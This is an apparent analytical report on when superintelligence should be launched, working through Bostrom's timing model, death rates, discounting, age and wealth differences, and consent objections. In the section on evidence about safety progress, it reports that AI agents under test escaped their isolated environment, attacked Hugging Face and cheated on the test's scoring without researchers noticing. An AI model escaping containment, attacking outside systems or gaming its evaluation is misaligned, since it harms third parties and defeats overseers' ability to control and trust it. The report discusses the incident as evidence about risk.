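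The rest concerns how safety research progresses. The optimists argue mainly that a slowdown would greatly increase the amount of safety work done before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers could follow up methods that they would otherwise abandon for lack of time, and test them on several generations of weaker models. They could also hand much of the work to closely controlled AI systems at or somewhat below the level of human experts. Timing matters because a five-year delay might achieve far more if it begins when such assistants are available than if it ends just before. Progress may be faster still once the system to be launched exists and researchers can study it directly.

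A sceptic may answer that researchers learn to make a technology safe mostly by building and using it, so a pause would take away the systems whose failures would have taught them something. Companies also have commercial reasons to correct faults in their products, so much of the useful work might happen without any delay. Yampolskiy also expects g to be small, but his reason is that he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so he would never launch one, whereas the sceptic would launch soon.

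Safety research also depends on more than time. A company can hire more researchers, or give them more computing power, without postponing anything. A delay should therefore be credited only with the fall in p that extra money could not have bought in the original schedule. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, but respondents were almost evenly divided over pace. Portfolio reports that 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Respondents were not estimating g, and those who preferred a faster pace may have been thinking of the benefits. Still, the answers give no sign that researchers in general expect a large gain from time alone.

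Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risk. His choice to stay is weak evidence that g is above zero, because well-informed people who thought otherwise would be less likely to stay. It also does not show whether the rate is 1% a year or 20%.

### Evidence on the rate

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. A direct measurement would compare the probability of catastrophe from the same launch at two dates, but that probability can't be observed at either date. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related objection to extinction forecasts in general, telling Scripps News that they don't meet the scientific requirement that a claim can be proved false. Her objection means that a decision about delay has to rely on indirect evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

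Survey answers are poor evidence of how much risk a year removes. The AI Impacts median for the danger doubled between 2023 and 2024, a year in which safety researchers were hard at work, but the danger itself may not have grown. The two rounds surveyed different people, and a researcher may become more worried after learning about a danger that already existed.

Incidents raise the same difficulty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. OpenAI's researchers did not know about the attack while running the test. Anyone who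 had assumed that developers could contain and watch their agents should now have a higher p. But the discovery did not itself make the next launch more dangerous, and may make it safer if developers fix what failed.

The properties of new models are more informative. According to an analyst at Bloomberg Economics quoted in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI maintains that Astra, the model it released in September 2026, is safer than its predecessors but may also be less transparent. Both changes affect p. A model that misbehaves less often lowers it, while a model that is harder to understand makes a remaining fault more likely to go unnoticed until after launch.

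The second effect can outweigh the first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose p is 20% at the start of the year, and better training lowers it by a tenth, to 18%. If the loss of transparency then raises it by a sixth, p ends the year at 21%. The rate of safety progress is then minus 5%, even though the training worked as intended.

Automation could also raise or lower the rate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and interviewees often worried that progress might accelerate out of public view. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that growth would be explosive. AI systems that can do research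 could work on alignment as well as on more powerful successors, so the effect on g depends on which work developers assign to them. If developers use most of these systems to make models more capable, a calendar year may bring several years' worth of new dangers but much less new protection.

All this evidence comes from years in which companies kept building stronger models, whereas g in the inequality describes a year of waiting. If developers stopped making their systems more capable and didn't change the methods that keep them transparent, the danger could hardly grow in the way the Astra example suggests. Safety researchers would be working on systems that stayed the same, so g should be higher than recent experience implies. Recent experience would be a better guide if a delay affected only the launch while training continued, or if computing power accumulated for use afterwards.

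Forecasters could at least estimate the effect of pace by giving separate probabilities for fast and slow development. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarian rule by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If forecasters estimated the probability of extinction with and without a year's delay, the difference would be Δp. These estimates would still be judgements, but forecasters would have to commit to values for both p and g, whereas most public estimates cover only p.

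## When should superintelligence arrive if only people now alive count?

The best launch date depends on p and g, but also on how quickly people die while they wait and how long they could live after a successful launch. Bostrom combines all four factors in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the basic version of his model, he judges each date by how many years people now alive can expect to live. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether the world is a simulation.

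### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 more years to live, which is roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes people would live about 1,400 years, the average if their yearly risk of dying stayed at 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old.

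If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability p, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 years from launching and 40 years from never launching. Launching gives more when

p < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds fewer years to people's lives. Suppose it improves medicine but cannot stop ageing, so people live another 60 years instead of 40. The limit then falls to 1 − 40/60, or one third. A better life after the launch raises both limits. If each year were twice as good as a year is now, they would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

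The 97% figure is easy to misread as an acceptable level of risk. Because p can also stand for the expected share of people killed, the same arithmetic favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. A reader of the forum version pointed this out and expected almost everyone to find such a launch reprehensible. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. It leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed, and the possibility that an extra year matters less to someone who already expects many. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers are the same. Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading, because he headed the table of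 these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

Another reason not to treat 97% as a standard for launching is that people can also wait. At a risk of 95%, launching immediately gives an average of 70 years, which is better than the 40 from never launching but may be far worse than waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching after 15.5 years gives an average of nearly 790.

The limit also depends on giving a catastrophe a value of zero, as if nothing worse than death could happen. Another reader objected that AI controlled by a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every catastrophe were as bad as a successful launch is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom raises the opposite possibility, that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. The highest tolerable chance of misalignment would then be above that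 of extinction, and he thinks it could plausibly be 100%. That would follow only if the survivors lived fairly well.

### The timing formula

In the timing model, the launch can happen at any moment from today onwards. Until then, people die at a constant yearly rate, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. Safety work lowers the catastrophe probability steadily from its starting value, p₀, so that after t years it is

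p = p₀e^(−rt)

Here r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form, −ln(1 − g). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The number of years that an average person can expect from a launch at time t is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the ordinary life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

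To find the best date, consider what a little more waiting does at any given moment. Safety work removes risk at a rate of r × p a year, which gives each person that much more chance of 1,400 years. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p of the same 1,400 years. The people who wait also get some ordinary life before they face the danger. A year of it is worth 1/1,400 of what they stand to win, and 1/1,400 is m₁. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

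r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

This is the inequality Δp × V > C again, with both sides divided by V. The left side is the risk removed per year, and the right side is the break-even risk reduction, now calculated from death rates.

As p falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so there is a single point at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The two sides are equal when p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is

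t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already at or below that level today, the best wait is zero.

If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to 18.6%. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. Waiting then lowers it at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, slightly more than the 1.9 or so needed to make waiting worthwhile. After eight months the risk has fallen to 18.6%, both rates are just under 2 points a year, and the wait should end.

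If the risk starts at 50%, waiting at first lowers it by 5.3 percentage points a year, more than the 1.2 needed to break even. The best wait is 9.4 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during that wait. But average life expectancy would still rise from 700 years without waiting to about 910, because those still alive at launch would have a much better chance of surviving it.

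Both launches happen at a risk of 18.6%. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at which waiting should stop, which depends only on the death rates and the rate of safety progress. People who disagree about how dangerous a launch would be today could therefore still agree on how safe it must become, if they agree about g.

### Fast and slow safety progress

The best wait is short if safety research goes very quickly, and also if it goes very slowly. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

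| Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% |

When safety progress is 1% a year, waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk in the first year, less than the 1.2 points needed to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. At 90% a year, nearly all the danger is gone within two years, and what remains is too small to justify more deaths from other causes. The wait is longest, at a little over nine and a half years, when progress is about 8% a year, because the risk falls fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slowly to remove most of the danger soon.

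The risk at launch changes far more than the wait does. The waits at 5% and 10% are almost the same length, but at 5% the launch has a nearly one-in-three chance of killing everyone. A short best wait therefore doesn't show that the launch is safe, since it may only mean that waiting longer would achieve little.

Very high starting risks lead to longer waits, and a starting risk of 99% with no safety progress means never launching. One entry in Bostrom's table wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the same as for a risk of 80%. A reader who programmed the model got 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

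### Does it have to be 1,400 years?

Another reader complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. But the reader was wrong about the timing. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10%, raising the figure from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a longer life increases the loss from dying in the launch as well as the loss from dying while waiting.

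Assuming shorter lives changes the result much more. If people could expect 60 years after a successful launch, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. Those who die while waiting would lose little more than they would have lost anyway, whereas a catastrophe would still deprive everyone of their remaining decades. The case for a quick launch therefore depends heavily on superintelligence being able to stop ageing.

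### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom varies the basic model in several ways. The results below all assume safety progress of 10% a year.

| What the model counts | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With a discount rate of 1.5% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 16.7% |
| With a discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
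| With a discount rate of 5% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 13.5% |
| 3%, and life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| 3%, and life after launch ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 32.4% |
| 3%, twice as good, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The *discount rate* here measures pure impatience, or how much less people value a year of life simply because it is further away. It doesn't include the risk of dying before then, because the model counts deaths separately. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

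Discounting takes away most of the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 years lived now, and the 40 ordinary years to about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. People have less reason to gamble the life they have, so they wait longer. If safety research made no progress and the risk were 50%, they would never launch.

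A better life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the best wait, because each year of waiting is a year spent on a worse life. At a discount rate of 3% and a starting risk of 50%, doubling the quality of life cuts the wait from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements shorten it by less and less. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because people would want to be as sure as possible of living to enjoy it.

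The quality of life after the launch also changes how discounting affects the best launch date. If life would be longer but no better, all the gains lie in the future, and discounting makes the launch less urgent. If life would also be better, waiting means missing some gains right away. Impatient people give these more weight, so a higher discount rate can bring the best date forward. With life twice as good and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%.

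Bostrom says that a higher discount rate shortens the wait, instead of lengthening it, when life after the launch would be sufficiently better than life now. His formula implies that the necessary gap depends on how fast safety improves. Life after the launch has to be only about 1.2 times as good as now if progress is 10% a year, but about 3.4 times as good if progress is 1% a year. His tables fit this. At 1% progress, with life only twice as good and a starting risk of 95%, a higher discount rate still lengthens the wait, from 39 years to 44 and then to 48.5. The risk at the end of these waits is still about 60%. When a launch is more likely to fail than succeed, people lose less by delaying it, however good life would be if it succeeded.

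The last row of the table also assumes that an extra year of life is worth less to people who already expect many. In Bostrom's model, the value of a life rises as x^(1−γ), where x is its length, discounted and adjusted for quality, and a higher γ means more caution. He sets γ at 0.26, in the middle of the range that health economists have found by studying how people value longer lives. This caution lengthens the wait from nothing to about a year when the starting risk is 20%, and by nearly two years when it is 50%.

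The risk aversion in Bostrom's tables is fairly mild. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but would take it if the prize were 2.6 times their remaining life. Someone with a γ of 0.35, the highest value he tries, would accept an even chance of death to triple their remaining life. Plenty of people would surely refuse that, and for them the best date is later than any in his tables for risk aversion.

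### How many people die while waiting?

The death rate before the launch matters more than most of these refinements, and Bostrom's value is too high for short waits. He uses a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years, but only about 0.77% of people died in 2025, less than a third of that rate.

The discrepancy arises because real death rates are not constant. Children and young adults seldom die, and the risk climbs steeply in old age, so most people now alive will die several decades from now. At a constant rate of 2.5% a year, about 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, whereas the true figure is probably closer to 8%. Bostrom's average lifetime is reasonable, but a model used to decide whether to wait eight months or eight years needs to match how many people die in those particular years.

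The rule for when to stop waiting still works if the death rate changes over time, as long as the current rate replaces m₀. For people now alive, a reasonable starting rate is about 0.75% a year. This is slightly below the rate for the whole world, which also counts babies who are born and die in the same year. The rate then rises as the group ages, because no children join it. The table shows the best waits under several assumptions about that rise, again with safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

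| Yearly death rate before launch | From 10% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.75%, constant | 4.8 years | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 0.75%, rising by 2% a year | 4.0 years | 9.5 years | 16.9 years |
| 0.75%, rising by 3.7% a year | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 14.9 years |

The eight-month wait becomes roughly 9 to 11 years. Even in the last row, which has the steepest rise because it was chosen to restore the 40-year average, the wait is more than eight years. The launch happens at a risk of 6% to 8% instead of 18.6%. At a starting risk of 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, Bostrom's death rate supports launching immediately, while the lower rates support waiting about four years or more.

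Deaths from wars or engineered pandemics during the wait could justify a higher rate, but raising it from 0.75% to 2.5% would require an extra 140 million deaths a year on average. A nearly 2% annual chance of something that kills everyone would produce that average, but anyone who believes in such a risk should state it openly instead of building it into an average lifespan.

The correction matters less when people are impatient and expect a better life after the launch, because deaths then account for only part of what they lose by waiting. With a discount rate of 3% and life twice as good, the lower death rates lengthen the best wait from zero to a little over two years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 6.7 years to between 10 and 11 when it starts at 50%. So an almost immediate launch is no longer best at 20%, but most people who call for a pause would still consider two years short.

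Bostrom accepts that lower mortality justifies a longer wait, and he applies this to medical breakthroughs that might come without superintelligence. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because that would add less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. One reader thought he should have made this possibility central to the paper and estimated its probability, because better medicine is the obvious alternative way to save the people he is concerned about.

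Other readers asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, a person who dies during the wait may not lose everything. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later date. He thinks there is at least some chance that existing methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone uses them, so for now they do little to reduce the number of deaths that matter in the model.

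In Bostrom's model, the wait eventually ends because the risk falls in the meantime. If the best wait today is three years, the best remaining wait a year from now will be two. A reader argued that the wait would never end, because the people alive a year from now will again have 40 years left on average, so they too will choose to wait three years, and so will everyone after them. This argument has a little more force with more accurate death rates, which rise with age. Children born during the wait keep the whole population younger than the group alive today, so people making the decision in nine years' time might prefer to wait for eleven. But the risk keeps falling, so the postponement is limited.

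### Counting deaths

A simpler way to judge a pause is to compare the deaths from ageing and other ordinary causes during it with the deaths expected from AI without it. One reader on the forum argued along these lines, without giving figures, that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress.

If the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, a five-year pause would lower it to 11.8%. Among 8.2 billion people, that is about 670 million fewer expected deaths from AI. About 63 million people die each year, so roughly 315 million would die during the pause. The pause would therefore save about twice as many lives as it loses. This comparison slightly understates the pause's benefit, because some of the 315 million would have died in a failed launch anyway.

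With a death rate of 2.5%, about 960 million people would die in those five years, and the pause would seem to do more harm than good. Whether a five-year pause seems to do more good than harm therefore depends on the death rate chosen, even when the assumptions about AI stay the same.

If the pause continued for ten years, the risk would fall to about 7%. Another year of pausing would then prevent about 57 million expected deaths from AI, fewer than the 63 million people who die each year of other causes. Counting deaths therefore gives much the same answer as the corrected timing model.

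The case for a shorter pause depends on the assumption that superintelligence would give everyone, old or young, the same enormously long life. If the new medicine added only a few years to old people's lives, a longer pause would be justified. The count also treats all 63 million deaths as preventable.

### How much does the exact date matter?

The formula gives precise dates, but the years around the best one are often nearly as good. With Bostrom's own death rate and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months, which gives an average of about 1,121 years of life. Launching immediately gives 1,120 years, and waiting five years gives 1,094. For someone who cares only about living as long as possible, waiting five years is about 2% worse than launching today.

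This makes the result sensitive to anything else people care about, even slightly. The reader who found the error in the table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same case, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, which would bring the risk down to about 6%. None of the cases in Bostrom's basic table still called for a launch within four years.

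They may have other reasons to accept that loss. In a comment on the forum version, Jan Kulveit argued that counting years of life leaves out much of what people now alive want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Existing people have these wishes, so there is no obvious reason to ignore them even if only existing people count.

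Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He pointed out that people may want a later date for their children's sake and an earlier one for their parents'. He also suggested that AI might make the world easier to understand, and said that most people already use technology they don't understand. He left the wish that the world should not end to a separate analysis of existential risk, though he has not promised to write one. He regards the view that only people now alive count as one part of a more complicated ethics, not as his overall position, and thinks it worth finding out what that view implies when taken alone.

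## Who gains from an early date, and who must agree to the risk?

The timing model gives a single best date because it uses one death rate for everybody, but real death rates vary widely. An 80-year-old in the United States has roughly a 6% chance of dying in the coming year. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year is in that person's interest only if it lowers that probability by about 4.7 percentage points. For a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.1%, the wait needs to lower it by only about 0.01 points.

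Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but he gives no dates by age. The figures above and in the table are this report's own calculations, made by applying his rule for when to stop waiting to each person's death rate. The table assumes that the yearly chance of death climbs steadily from 0.1% at age 30 to 6% at age 80, that safety progress is 10% a year, and that everyone who survives the launch can expect to live 1,400 more years.

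| Age now | Chance of dying this year | Points a year's wait must remove | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 17.5 years | 3% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 13 years | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 8.4 years | 8% |
| 65 | 1.8% | 1.3 | 2.1 years | 16% |
| 80 | 6% | 4.7 | none | 20% |

Safety work lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points in the first year, so people over about 70 do best with an immediate launch. If the launch came on the best date for a 30-year-old, an 80-year-old would have about a one in ten chance of living to see it. If it came on the best date for the 80-year-old, the 30-year-old would face a 20% chance of death instead of 3%.

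Illness has the same effect as age. A patient with a 20% chance of dying this year would want to delay AI by a year only if that year's safety work cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 4%.

Old people have the most to gain from an early launch if superintelligence can make them young again, as these results assume. They would gain very little if it could only slow further ageing. Suppose an 80-year-old with nine years left would have twelve after a successful launch. Launching at a 20% risk would give her an average of 9.6 years, barely more than she has already, and at any risk above 25% she would be better off if nobody ever launched.

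### Rich and poor

Wealth matters through the quality of life. Bostrom argues that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose in a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. To see how large the effect is, take three people with the same 0.75% death rate and a discount rate of 3%, again at a risk of 20%:

- Someone whose life would be longer but no better would wait even if the year removed no risk at all, because an ordinary life is already worth slightly more to them than an 80% chance of a very long one.
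- Someone whose life would become twice as good needs the year to remove about 1.5 points.
- Someone whose life would become ten times as good needs it to remove about 2.7 points.

If safety work removes 2.1 points, the first two should want to wait and the third should want to launch now.

Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have, on average, less time to wait for advanced AI than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because so many people in poor countries are young.

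All of this assumes that the poor would share in the benefits. One reader of the forum version asked why everyone should expect a longer life, since governments might exclude some countries and the rich might keep the best treatments. In the reader's extreme case, only about 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. That would raise humanity's average remaining life by about four hours, while everybody shared the risk. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit most. The answer matters a great deal to his claim about the poor, because someone who expects to receive nothing has no reason to accept any risk.

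### Extra weight for the worse off

When interests conflict, a planner could add up everyone's expected years. But many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*. This differs from the familiar point that a poor person gets more out of $100 than a rich one. In Bostrom's example, a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit from the money as much as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still prefer to give it to the poor person.

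He argues that this view favours an earlier launch. The worse off have less to lose from the gamble, and old or ill people are less able to wait for better odds. If their interests count for more, the best date for the whole population moves closer to the best date for them.

An invented population of ten shows how far the best launch date might move when the planner gives more weight to people at high risk of dying. Nine people have a 0.2% chance of dying each year and one has a 6% chance, and these rates stay constant. The risk from launching starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 10% of its current level each year. If the planner weights everyone equally, the best wait is about 17 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If the person at high risk counts three times as much as each of the others, the best wait falls to about six years and the risk at launch rises to about 10%, so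 the other nine accept roughly three times the danger for the sake of one person.

Age complicates the argument because a planner has to decide whether an old person is badly off for having little time left or well off for having already lived a long life. Bostrom compares four answers to this question.

| Who counts as badly off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
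| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be short | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier there, unclear in poor countries |
| People who have not yet had about seventy years | The young | Much later |

Bostrom tests the second answer with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. If the stronger claim belonged to whoever had lived fewer years, it would be the 10-year-old's, which he finds implausible. He thinks their claims are equal, as the third answer implies, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger because the 20-year-old has less time left.

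The third answer has a surprising result in rich countries, where people now aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives if life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently. Children can expect decades of medical progress, and people aged 100 have already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear.

### Are seventy years enough?

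The fourth answer supports the longest delay. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. On a strict version, a launch would give a 30-year-old who would otherwise reach seventy no extra years that count, and could take away forty. Only a better quality of life could then justify any risk.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it appeals to people because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and dependence, and they mistake their dislike of those conditions for a belief that a long life has no further value. A successful launch might restore the old to full health, among friends and relatives who also expected to live on. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange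 for excellent health. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted the time, and those still alive a year later were even less willing to trade it.

The study is good evidence against the strict view, since these patients wanted more time even in poor health. It doesn't show that a year at 85 is worth as much as a year at 25, because nobody asked the patients to compare the two. But a weaker version of the full cup does little to undermine Bostrom's case for launching at some point. If years after seventy count for only a tenth as much as earlier ones, a successful launch still gives the 30-year-old the equivalent of 176 years instead of 40. Launching immediately would then be better than never launching as long as the risk is below 77%, which is lower than the 97% limit but still very high.

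His criticism is weaker against a related view, "fair innings", which the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams have discussed. On this view, people who die young have missed a share of life that others received. Bostrom distinguishes it from the full cup because someone who holds it can agree that an 81st year is precious, and still think a child has a stronger claim to reach 20 than an 80-year-old has to reach 100. A failed launch would kill every child alive, whereas most of those who died during a wait would be old. Fair innings therefore supports a later date, and the Tsevat study provides no evidence against the view.

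The prioritarian argument has the same problem more generally. Bostrom gives extra weight to people who would fare badly if nobody launched superintelligence. A planner could instead give that weight to those who fare worst in the actual outcome. After a failed launch, these would be the children, because they would have had the shortest lives.

### Wanting more than a long life

People also care about each other. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out.

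Concern for family can change whether a person prefers to wait, even though its effects cancel out across the population. A year of safety work removes 2.1 points of risk. Suppose the 80-year-old in the table cares about each of her four young grandchildren as much as herself. For the five of them together, a year's wait has to remove only about one point, so she would now prefer to wait. A young man who cares equally about himself and his 80-year-old grandmother would need the wait to remove 2.4 points, so he would now prefer to launch. Concern for family can therefore change both their minds and still leave the population divided.

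Affection cancels out in this calculation only between people who are alive. Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out his concern for future generations. Nobody in those generations can want an earlier launch for his sake, so nothing offsets his wish for a safer one.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He asked readers to imagine telling a politician that everyone in the world would become infertile but otherwise live happily until they died. He was confident that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though the living would lose nothing if only years of life counted.

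Another reader replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future. Birth rates are falling worldwide, political debate is mostly about the living, and emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate. The reader also cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, which found that "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad" when asked in the plainest way. On this account, most people put themselves, their families and their friends first, and Bostrom's calculation comes close to what they want.

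Bostrom similarly argued that "benefit current citizens" describes governments better than "benefit all possible future people equally". They spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and they often leave debts for later generations to pay. He did not claim that governments hold any consistent moral view.

Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about the living, but pointed out that caring less is very different from not caring. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the other reader's defence. In Bostrom's model, a five-year wait when the risk starts at 20% reduces a person's life expectancy by about 2%. Someone who cares much more about the living than about future generations can still accept that loss for a better chance that humanity survives.

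The evidence from behaviour is also weaker than it looks. A couple who decide against a third child may still care whether anyone has children. Emissions may rise even if most people care about the climate, because each country gains from burning fuel and shares the harm with everyone else. The survey finding is more direct, but it concerns the plainest version of the question, and people asked to think about what extinction would prevent might answer differently.

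### Would earlier generations have gambled?

Habryka also argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, each would have staked everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Imagine a generation with an average of 40 years left that could try a dangerous elixir. If it worked, everyone would live another 1,400 years, and if it failed, everyone would die. Counting only years of life, the gamble is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2.9%. With one chance in a thousand, people could expect an average of 1.4 years instead of 40, so the gamble would not be worthwhile.

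The objection is much stronger, though, when longer lives are at stake. If the elixir offered a million years, a 1 in 25,000 chance of success would be enough to justify taking it. Some of the refinements in Bostrom's paper prevent this. A discount rate of 3% makes even an endless life worth only about 33 years lived now, so people would refuse the elixir unless it was more likely than not to work. But these refinements assume that people are impatient, or cautious about their own lives. A patient generation that was willing to take risks would have had no reason to hold back for the sake of its descendants, who include everyone alive today.

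This generation may have a real prospect of living for centuries, which no earlier generation had. That changes the odds, but the objection is about what people are entitled to stake once the odds are good enough. Bostrom did not discuss the example in his replies to Habryka. He defended the value of working out what a moral view implies, as he had done in earlier papers for the view that counts future people.

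Habryka went further and compared the view to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. This is unfair, because a planner who gives equal weight to eight billion lives is not being selfish and, as another reader pointed out, some people who devote much of their lives to charity sincerely hold such views. The elixir argument is a better objection to the view.

### Whose consent?

In the 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström argued that nobody should take a risk of this size without informed consent. He repeats the demand in his response to Bostrom. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits is "a bit much", so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

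Kulveit raised the same issue, objecting that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner who adds up welfare, as if the patient's own wishes did not matter. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help the patient make it. An analysis of how each date would affect people is useful whoever ought to choose. He added that the actual outcome will probably depend on processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how various groups might want to nudge it.

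This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström. A surgeon who has worked out that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs permission to perform it. A company or government launching superintelligence would likewise need permission, even if the calculation favoured the launch.

Majority consent is already a large compromise compared with medical consent, which covers only the patient who gives it. If two-thirds of humanity agreed to a launch, about 2.7 billion people would face the risk without agreeing to it. Many of them would be children, who have the most years at stake and could not vote.

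A vote might also produce a much later date than the one that gives people the most years in total. Suppose everyone voted for the wait that was best for themselves, using the figures in the table, and the voter in the middle was 40 years old. The majority would settle on a wait of about 13 years. Roughly three-quarters of today's 80-year-olds would die before the launch. Each of them would have only one vote, despite having far more to lose from the wait than a 40-year-old.

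Two readers of the forum version disagreed about whether the old and the sick should have to consent to a delay. One said that a government that blocked AI companies from speeding up medicine would harm patients, just as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. The other said that patients would lose a benefit but the government would not harm them, since the disease would kill them and nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists have not yet made. This second view fits the common belief that a researcher does not need patients' permission to retire early.

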